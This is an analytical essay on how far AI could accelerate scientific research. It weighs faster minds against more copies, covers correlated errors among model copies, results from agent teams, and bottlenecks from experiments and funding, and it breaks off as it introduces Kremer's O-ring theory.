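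Artificial intelligence now saves some people time, but there is little evidence on how much of that time goes to research. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers and software developers. Users of AI chatbots reported saving around 3 percent of their working time, and most of them spent it on other work tasks. *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), by Wei Jiang and colleagues, used American time diaries and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. Neither study covered scientists as a separate group, and both describe AI systems much weaker than today's.

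Researchers may not get to keep the hours that AI saves them on paperwork. The National Academies found that new requirements had largely offset earlier gains in efficiency, and that 62 percent of the research regulations issued or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. Scientists also compete for limited grant money, so they may use the time saved to write more proposals. If AI halves the time it takes to write a proposal and everyone submits twice as many, each applicant spends as long on proposals as before, and reviewers have twice as many to read.

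## What a mind that thinks faster adds

Nobody can work more than 168 hours a week, but a faster mind would get more done in each hour. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (passage reproduced in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024).

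The thesis takes an afternoon only if it doesn't depend on anything from outside, such as a letter from an archive or a result from a laboratory. The emulation is also no cleverer than the person it copies. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says that some people probably could never understand linear algebra, however long they lived, and running faster would not help them either.

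A fast mind could still gain experience that no person has time for. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine AI researchers spending the equivalent of a million years on an area of mathematics that is five years old. One mind would have to run 200,000 times as fast as a person to do that alone, so their scenario also depends on many minds learning in parallel.

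### A hundred times faster or a hundred times as many

The earlier formula for research effort treats speed and numbers alike. To see how they differ, suppose that everything in research runs s times faster, including the experiments. The same events happen in the same order, but each takes 1/s of the time. If the stock of ideas would have followed the path A(t), it now follows A(st), and new ideas arrive at the rate

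dA/dt = s θ L^λ A^φ

where L is now the effort at normal speed. The duplication exponent λ does not apply to s, because there are no additional people to repeat each other's work. Two laboratories that were racing for the same result still duplicate each other, but both finish sooner.

If there are instead N times as many researchers working in parallel at normal speed, the rate is

dA/dt = N^λ θ L^λ A^φ

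With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries ten times as fast, so they do a century's work in ten years. If the whole research process runs a hundred times faster, the same work takes one year, whatever λ is. The second result depends heavily on experiments speeding up too. If a tenth of a project's time goes to waiting for cells to grow, even instant thinking makes the project only ten times as fast.

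More minds help less than faster ones because some steps need the result of the step before. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives the example of adding up a list. One processor needs 1,023 additions, one after another, to add 1,024 numbers. But 512 processors can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. Using more than 512 doesn't make the sum any faster. Extra processors hardly help at all in calculating how three bodies move under each other's gravity, because each position depends on the one before. Faster processors shorten both calculations.

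*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific labor is routine and the other 10 percent is a chain of insights, each depending on the last, then adding AI agents can speed up the work at most tenfold. The paper attributes this limit to the structure of discovery, not to a weakness of AI. But the limit only applies to adding more agents. If a faster mind worked through the chain of insights ten times as fast, the limit would rise to a hundredfold.

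*Superintelligence 5* goes further and suggests that one fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, since it can do the members' work in turn and has nobody to coordinate with. The reading guide mentions one possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but suggests that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This may be hard because a single mind always knows its own best result so far. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, the groups in which everyone could see the best result gave up the alternatives too early.

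### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky argued that the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is time, in the sense of room for events to happen one after another. He called this "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity.

Neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, however many billions of neurons work side by side. Computers can perform far more steps in a row. Yudkowsky calculated that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 performs about a hundred times as many operations, one after another, in a day. He acknowledged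 that an operation such as a multiplication is far simpler than a remark, so the comparison shows only that computers have room for very long chains of reasoning.

Yudkowsky also offered evidence that thinking scales poorly with the number of people doing it. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a team that more than 50,000 people joined, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example considerably.

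Yudkowsky's main evidence was that progress has stayed roughly constant despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, a pattern Chollet also pointed to. He concluded that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people, though this was his impression as an outsider to most fields. He recognized several possible explanations for the pattern. Discoveries may have to come in sequence, problems may be getting harder, or scientific institutions may waste most of the people they add. Only the first would make speed more valuable than numbers for every kind of mind. Yudkowsky thought the third most plausible, and if he was right, artificial researchers working without those institutions could gain much more from numbers than people do.

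He also did not expect faster hardware to drive an intelligence explosion, because processors had become little faster at serial work since 2004 and the first advanced AI might need so much hardware that it ran slower than a person. He expected better algorithms to matter more. He answered the objection that fast thinkers would just wait for their instruments by pointing out that most laboratories close overnight while their researchers sleep, which suggests that thinking limits the pace of their work. He accepted that instruments do limit particle physics and astronomy, and gave mathematics as the opposite extreme, a field limited only by the speed of thought.

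### When a result is worth having sooner

Anything that can be found will probably be found eventually. Sandberg therefore uses Bostrom's idea that a discovery is worth only the benefit of having the answer sooner. Suppose people would find a cure in 20 years. Researchers ten times as fast would find it in two years, so patients would have it 18 years earlier. Researchers a hundred times as fast would find it in about ten weeks, but patients would gain less than two more years. For a single discovery, most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. Further increases add much only if researchers go on to other problems, which may be harder or matter less.

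Speed can matter more when there is a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to calculate. An airbag's control unit has to decide whether to inflate the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. Once a system can meet such a deadline, more speed adds little unless the designer uses it to improve the decision. Research has deadlines too, such as the end of a grant or a career. No one person could finish a proof that takes 200 years of thought, but a mind running a hundred times faster could finish it in two years.

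When computers keep getting faster, a long job can finish sooner if it starts later. Sandberg cites a 1999 calculation of this effect by Chris Gottbrath and colleagues. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a job that would take ten years on today's machine finishes soonest if its owner waits 3.3 years, buys a new machine and runs the job in 2.2 years, for a total of 5.5 years. Jobs that would take less than about 2.2 years on today's machine should start at once. The same reasoning could apply to a long project for an artificial researcher whose successors will be much faster, provided that nobody needs the early results to build those successors.

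Sandberg also warns that a fast decision can be a poor one, because it may come before the evidence is available. A doctor who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait as long as any other doctor to learn whether a patient has recovered.

### When the rest of the world seems slow

Messages take the same physical time to arrive however fast their readers think. Cannell's *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes how this would seem to a mind running a million times faster than a person. It would live through a year every thirty seconds or so. Light would seem to travel at 300 meters a second, about the speed of a jet airliner, and an answer from a distant website would seem to take a day or two. A connection carrying a gigabyte a second would seem to carry a kilobyte a second, so the mind would have to keep its own copy of anything it used often.

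Cannell expects groups of very fast minds to drift apart. When messages took months to cross a continent, people came up with new words and customs faster than these could spread, and languages split. Very fast minds would face the same conditions even on a modern network. Their groups would develop separate bodies of knowledge, and each would rediscover much of what the others already knew.

How serious this is depends greatly on how fast the minds think. A signal now takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to cross the world and back. The table shows how long 0.2 seconds would seem to minds running at different speeds.

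| Speed relative to a person | How long the round trip seems |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes |
| 1 million | 2.3 days |
| 1 billion | 6.3 years |

For a mind running at a million times normal speed, messages would seem to take about as long as letters sent through a good postal service. Victorian scientists worked together with similar delays, and the limited capacity of the network would probably be a bigger problem. At a billion times normal speed, an exchange of messages would take years of the mind's own time, and Cannell's comparison with scattered peoples is more convincing. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an artificial mind could slow down while it waited.

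### How fast present systems are

The million-fold figure usually comes from comparing microprocessors with neurons. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster and concludes that, all else being equal, AIs could think at least a million times faster than people.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) explains why the two speeds differ. An AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful piece of thinking takes only one tick. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires around 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence, and a chip needs about 100 microseconds to do each one efficiently, so a token takes 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million ticks. At that rate, 50 tokens a second, Erdil estimates that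 a model wrote about 20 words a second, compared with one for a fast typist.

Faster hardware already exists. In 2025, the chip company Cerebras advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for one of OpenAI's smaller models, which is over a thousand words a second at Erdil's rate of conversion. Gwern (2025) argues in *llms can be faster* that such hardware is a better guide than an ordinary chat service to how fast a human-level AI could run. The chip's clock speed still doesn't show how fast such an AI would be. One commenter on Erdil's post thought that a chip with separate circuits for every connection in a model could run about a million times faster than a brain, but estimated that it would need about 300,000 times as much silicon. Erdil doubted that signals could cross such a large device quickly enough.

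Words per second is also a poor measure of thinking speed, because systems need different numbers of words to solve the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25 minutes by writing 30,000 words of reasoning at 20 words a second, and a person takes two hours. The model is about five times faster, although it writes twenty times as fast as the person types. A smaller model writes faster still but may never find the answer. A system can also match a person's ability but take longer. Erdil recalls that in 1997 chess programs on home computers could match the best players, but only with vastly more time to think.

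### The time to a finished result

The most useful measure for research is the time it takes to get a result that someone can rely on, including failed attempts and checking. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, estimates the time saved when an expert asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, tries again if it is not good enough, and does the job by hand if the model still fails. Even with these steps included, the models of 2025 showed the potential to save experts time.

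With a single attempt, the average time per job is

time = m + c + (1 − p) H

where m is the model's working time, c the time for checking, p the chance that the work is good enough and H the time the expert needs to do the job alone. Suppose a job takes the expert eight hours, the model ten minutes and the check one hour, and half the model's attempts succeed. The average is then about 5.2 hours. The model works 48 times as fast as the expert, but the job gets done only about 1.5 times as fast. An infinitely fast model would reduce the average to five hours, while a model that succeeded nine times in ten would reduce it to two. At this stage, greater reliability is worth far more than greater speed.

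The calculation changes when software can check the work, because failed attempts then use only machine time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues mention in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AI ported Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, to another programming language in under two weeks. If a programmer can translate and test 100 lines a day, a team of ten would have needed about two years, or some fifty times as long. This estimate is rough, and translating a program is easier than inventing one. The gain may also owe as much to many copies of a model working at once as to the speed of each copy.

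### One fast mind and nine million researchers

The world had 8.85 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, according to UNESCO's 2021 science report. With the 2,000-hour working year used earlier, an equally able artificial mind that never stops would do the work of 4.38 of them at human speed. It would have to run about 20,000 times as fast as a person to add 1 percent to the world's research effort, and two million times as fast to match all of it.

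This count assumes that the human researchers never duplicate each other's work. If they do, one fast mind can replace many more of them. The table gives the number of people who would make discoveries at the same rate as the single mind, if neither has to wait for experiments.

| Speed of the single mind | Equivalent researchers, λ = 1 | Equivalent researchers, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19 |
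| 10 | 44 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 438 | 190,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,380 | 19 million |

With λ at 0.5, the mind would need to run at only about 680 times normal speed to match all the world's researchers. But that value makes little sense for all researchers at once, because chemists and linguists do not repeat each other's work. The last column is more realistic for a crowded field in which many groups pursue the same few results, and the middle column is more realistic for researchers spread over unrelated problems.

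Genewein and colleagues reserve the term superintelligence for a system that can outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, and suggest it would also finish at least ten times sooner. For a group of 20,000, a single mind no cleverer than one of the experts would have to run about 46,000 times as fast as a person if λ is 1, and about 320 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

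## Whether copies of one artificial mind count as many thinkers

To express the copies of a model in human terms, forecasters use a simple division:

number of AI researchers = computing power available for running models ÷ computing power needed for one researcher's worth of work

If a company's chips can produce 50 million tokens a second and each copy writes 50 a second, the chips can run a million copies at once. If ten copies do as much research as one person, the million copies count as 100,000 researchers. Anyone who knows how many chips the company has can estimate the number of copies. The number of copies needed to match one person depends on how good the model is at research, which is much harder to measure.

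### A workforce that grows 25-fold a year

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast the number of copies could grow. They use a model's price to estimate what it costs to run. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model that scored higher on a test of general knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall, or roughly tenfold a year. They also estimate, mainly from Nvidia's chip production, that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If both gains go entirely into running more copies, the AI workforce grows 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent.

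The paper's example starts with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, and about ten million human ones. If the AI group grew 25-fold a year, it would match the human group in size after about 17 months.

The tenfold figure is the less certain of the two inputs, because prices also fall when sellers accept lower profits or when chips get cheaper, which the 2.5-fold figure already partly reflects. MacAskill and Moorhouse further support it by noting that effective training compute, the computing power used for training adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They assume that doubling it halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But according to a footnote in the same paper, halving the cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Models would then become only about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, and the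 workforce would grow eightfold a year. It would take a little over two years to match the human workforce, so their conclusion still holds fairly comfortably.

Some inputs have changed since the paper appeared. The price comparison was based on models that answer a question directly, but AI systems now often do research tasks as agents, which use tools and work through many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites an Anthropic report that teams of agents use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. If one researcher's worth of work takes 15 times as many tokens, that cancels about ten months of 25-fold annual growth. But agents have also improved faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. They wrote that the length of task an AI could complete doubled about every seven months. METR, which measures this, put the doubling time since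 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate progress from research effort using the idea production function, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With these values, effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that decade. This is more than the 64-fold rise calculated earlier because their λ is lower and the effort builds up gradually instead of jumping at the start. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year and produces more than 300 years of progress in ten years, if research requires only thinking. They add that λ may be closer to 1 for AI because adding copies does not lower average ability, but it could also be lower if the copies think alike.

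### When a million copies equal ten

Asking ten members of one household how they will vote tells a pollster less than asking ten strangers. The statistician Leslie Kish published a correction for this in 1965, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply to AI:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The errors of any two copies have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Averaging the copies' judgments cancels only the errors that differ. If one copy's errors have variance σ², the average of N copies has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. This makes it as reliable as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes.

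| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

Researchers have mostly measured correlations well above 0.1, even between different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates (rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities). Answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

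In the Fermi study, repeated answers from the same model scattered independently around its typical answer, which was often wrong. With enough copies, a user would learn precisely what the model tends to answer, but little more about the truth.

Voting has the same weakness. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 votes by 28 models and showed that shared errors keep a majority's error rate above a minimum, no matter how many members vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent, but voting did not always select it. Voting works better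 on problems with many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer can then get the most votes even if fewer than half the attempts reach it.

Discussing a question can make copies more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a small model debate over three rounds. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies gave no more variety of answers than one. On mathematical problems, copies that revised their answers without debating kept about as much variety as six independent minds, while copies that debated kept less than two independent minds would.

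### Separate tasks and checkable answers

Kish's formula applies when people combine many judgments into one, but not when copies work on different tasks, because their results then add up instead of being averaged. Suppose 100 copies each try to prove a different theorem, and each has a 60 percent chance of success. The expected number of proofs is 60 however correlated their successes are, although a high correlation makes the total less predictable, because a gap in the model's knowledge affects every copy. For work like this, λ is close to 1 as long as there are enough separate tasks worth doing.

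The formula also gives much too low a figure when copies attempt the same problem and someone can check which attempt is best. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten independent attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. A correlation of ρ between attempts multiplies this gain by √(1 − ρ). At a ρ of 0.1, a million copies count as only ten independent thinkers when their opinions are averaged, but their best attempt is still about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, as good as the best of nearly 300,000 independent attempts.

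Even so, going from ten attempts to a million only about triples the gain. Copies therefore add much more when they work on different problems than when they all try the same one. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, extra attempts may all fail.

### Whether copies have different ideas

Copies of one mind may all choose the same approach unless somebody divides the work among them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each from 25 models, then used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Answers by the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media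 page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that these scores are hard to interpret because the study didn't measure how similar people's answers would be. They also found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs that express different ideas still score above 0.8 because both answer the same request. But the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

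When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher, so the models can produce unusual ideas but rarely do so unprompted. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Neither study had models generate research ideas, so the results are only indirect evidence about duplication in science.

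Attempts to create more variety have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which lets a model choose less likely words without becoming incoherent, but similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61 percent of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably increased variety. This is encouraging because a user can easily give each copy different instructions. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, mixing models from different families was the only change that raised the ceiling on the effective number. Yet in the Fermi study, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so a mixed group may be less independent than its members' different names suggest.

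### When teams of agents do better

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams had up to four agents and used one of four structures, from working separately to working under a coordinator. To keep the comparison fair, a single agent could take as many steps as a whole team. The table shows the range of results across the four kinds of team.

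| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. They did well in finance, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, where making an object takes a few steps that depend on one another, teams wasted their effort on messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents hurts performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. That threshold is rough because their statistical model explains only 37 percent of the variation in results, and the software and command-line tests used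 just 20 tasks each.

Many reports that teams do better rest on an unfair comparison, according to *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies. Five agents that debate for two rounds do ten pieces of work, while the single agent they are compared with often makes only one attempt. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, debate 71.5 percent, and a simple vote among five separate attempts 74.7 percent. Across the audit, teams were about 4 percentage points less accurate than single models that could make several attempts or use a similar budget. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) also found no significant advantage for a team of a planner, an executor and a critic.

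Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a mathematical reason why debate adds so little. If every agent has the same evidence, their messages add no new information about the answer, although discussion can still help them use the evidence they have. Researchers who have run different experiments can give each other new information. A test in which all the copies read the same exam question may therefore underestimate what copies could do in a laboratory.

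Agents working on long tasks are closer to that situation, because each tries different things and sees different results. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a fairly small model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including formal proofs and fast computer code. A program scored every attempt, and teammates could post findings on a shared forum. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. On one task, turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

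Wang and colleagues also compared a single team of 100 with ten teams of ten on four of the tasks. The ten smaller teams did better on all four, by 8 to 30 percent. Agents copied each other quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach. Similarly, in the human experiments, partly connected groups found the best recipes. The evidence on large teams is limited, since each team size had only one to five runs per task.

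On one of the tasks, extra time helped less than an extra copy. Doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for 6 hours raised it by about 5 points. For today's agents, more thinking time does not always have the advantage over more copies that Yudkowsky expected.

Teams can also be expensive. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams outperformed single agents on long programming tasks but cost three to seven times as much. A team of 17 agents built from different models came within 1.4 points of a strong team of five identical agents, at 70 percent lower cost. A count of AI researchers should allow for the extra computing power that teams use, because if a team needs five times as much per task as a single agent, the same data center can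 work on only a fifth as many tasks.

### What copies have that people lack

All copies of a model share one training run, so even a model that learns very inefficiently can need little training computation per copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ computing operations. They suppose that a model might need 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many, to become equally capable. If the developer then runs 100,000 copies, the training computation per copy is the same as for a person, and with a million copies it is a tenth of that.

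Copies can also share skills in a way that people cannot. A surgeon who has mastered an operation has to teach it to each student, but a developer who improves a model can replace every copy with the improved version. Copies have more trouble sharing what they learn during a job, because today's agents mostly have to write it down for others to read. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of one to seven agents a memory that carried over between research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but with one model, a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task.

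A laboratory loses a researcher's experience when the researcher retires. A company can keep a model for as long as it stores the files, but in practice companies withdraw models much sooner than people retire. Kim and colleagues could not run Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their six tests because Anthropic had withdrawn it in February 2026, about a year after its release. Its successors start with more ability, but they have only the parts of its working experience that someone recorded or used in their training.

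### One ability or many

Counting AI researchers as a single workforce assumes that they can do all kinds of research. In a November 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that rapid gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to most other work. He compares an AI industry that excels only in those fields to a country that trains all its people in mathematics and tries to support itself by selling mathematical advice. They might be very able, but the world needs only a limited amount of that advice, and it does little to improve other professions.

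Hanson accepts that people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. He thinks this is more likely because their brains are better at using a large inherited collection of specific skills than because, as another view holds, they have a few general methods for learning. If the general methods were the reason, an AI that found them could quickly pick up any job. On Hanson's account, an AI without the inherited collection would have to acquire the skills field by field. He expects that even an explosion of ability in mathematics and code would take decades to spread through the economy.

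As evidence, Hanson notes that the total wages paid to programmers have not noticeably risen, although economists would expect them to if AI had made programmers much more productive. A commenter replied that capable programming agents were only about a year old and most companies had not yet been through an annual pay review. Hanson's prediction also assumes that customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper.

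There is evidence for one general ability in both people and language models. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later mental tests have shown the same pattern. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that a single factor accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between language models across a range of standard tests. Training on a large body of text also gave models some skill in law, poetry and chemistry, so developers did not have to build a separate system for each.

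However, larger models usually train on more of everything, so their scores in different subjects could rise together even if learning one subject didn't help with another. Tests of practical work also show a looser connection. Across nine models that Kim and colleagues used, an index of reasoning, programming and knowledge correlated at only 0.45 with success on their six kinds of task, though nine models are too few to be conclusive. A more direct test would give a model extra training in mathematics and code alone, then measure how much less training it needs to learn a subject such as archaeology.

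If Hanson is right, forecasters would have to count AI researchers separately for each field, since a million copies might add a million mathematicians but hardly any archaeologists. Narrow systems can still contribute a great deal. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, although it cannot do a biologist's other work and would not count as a researcher.

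## Where experiments, money and institutions set the pace

Faster minds and extra copies shorten only the part of research that consists of thinking. Suppose that thinking takes up a share s of the time a discovery needs, and that it becomes k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls from 1 to (1 − s) + s/k, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
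|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would do little to speed up programs with many steps that must run in order. If thinking takes half the time, a mind a thousand times faster finishes the work only slightly sooner than one ten times faster. Only thinking that holds up the work counts toward s. A biologist who plans the next experiment while the cells for the current one grow would not finish sooner by planning faster.

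Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". On his blog, The Technium, he argues that no mind could learn how the human body works just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that solving problems also takes data, experience and creativity.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this kind of objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results, but argue that better thinking reduces the waiting. Old data may already contain the answer, one complicated experiment can replace several simple ones, and many quick, rough tests side by side can replace a slow, reliable one. If better thinking divides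 the waiting time by n, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s)/n + s/k)

With s at 50 percent and k at 1,000, the speed-up is 2 if n is 1, but almost 10 if n is 5. Much of the disagreement is about the size of n. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers test constantly because tests are cheap, while space probe designers work everything out in advance because a launch is expensive. People can replace tests with thought when they have to. But probe designers can rely on laws of motion that earlier observations confirmed very precisely, and nobody has comparable laws for a human cell.

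The formula describes a single project. A field that runs ten times as many projects at once can make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each takes as long as before. The supply of laboratories, volunteers and research budgets then limits how many projects it can run.

### How strongly research tasks hold each other back

Benjamin Jones, who wrote about the burden of knowledge, divides research into many tasks instead of two kinds of time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. As σ approaches zero, the worst-performed task determines how fast research advances.

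Jones mostly assumes a σ of 0.5, equivalent to −1 for the parameter he uses. The pace of progress then follows the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. If one of two equally important tasks produces 1 and the other 1,000, their ordinary average is about 500, but their harmonic mean is about 2. Amdahl's law likewise gives an overall speedup of about 2 when thinking originally accounts for half the total time and becomes a thousand times faster.

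In Jones's model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget as productively as it can. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to machines and γ the share of tasks that machines already do. Machines then become m times as productive, and people keep only a fraction h of their present tasks. For each dollar spent, progress speeds up by

speed-up = [x m^(σ−1) (1 − h(1 − γ))/γ + h(1 − x)]^(−1/(1−σ))

About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor, so Jones sets x at one-third. For γ he uses one-half as an illustration. With σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to

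speed-up = 1 ÷ [(2 − h)/(3√m) + 2h/3]²

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they do now | 2.25 |
| The same, but for only half of those tasks | 1.44 |
| Machines take over every task at their present productivity | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 25% of people's tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 |

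In the second row, AI does half of the machines' work, while microscopes, buildings and electricity stay as they are. The last row is an upper limit, because it requires telescopes and centrifuges to become infinitely productive too. All these speed-ups are initial and fade if ideas get harder to find.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asked about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task, and Jones took up the question. In Jones's model, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence equals the machines' share of research spending for small improvements. That share is about a third, so machines that are 1 percent better speed up progress by about a third of 1 percent. The effect shrinks as the machines improve.

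Amodei lists slow experiments, missing data and human laws among the limits, but he thinks intelligence will make it possible to get around many of them. With σ at 0.5, the tenfold speed-up he forecasts for biology requires AI to take over slightly more than half of people's research tasks, even if it does them infinitely well. Machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI does 60 percent of the tasks, and ten times as productive if it does 80 percent.

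The evidence for a σ of 0.5 is indirect. Jones relies on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ for hundreds of fields and found a median of about 0.5. That study compared teams with different members, not laboratories with different machines. Jones also observes that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence about a machine that does one task very well, but weaker evidence about one that takes over most tasks at once.

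### Weak links in the whole economy

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after cold weather stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. Kremer later named a theory of production after these seals, because in many kinds of work one bad part, or weak link, can ruin everything else.

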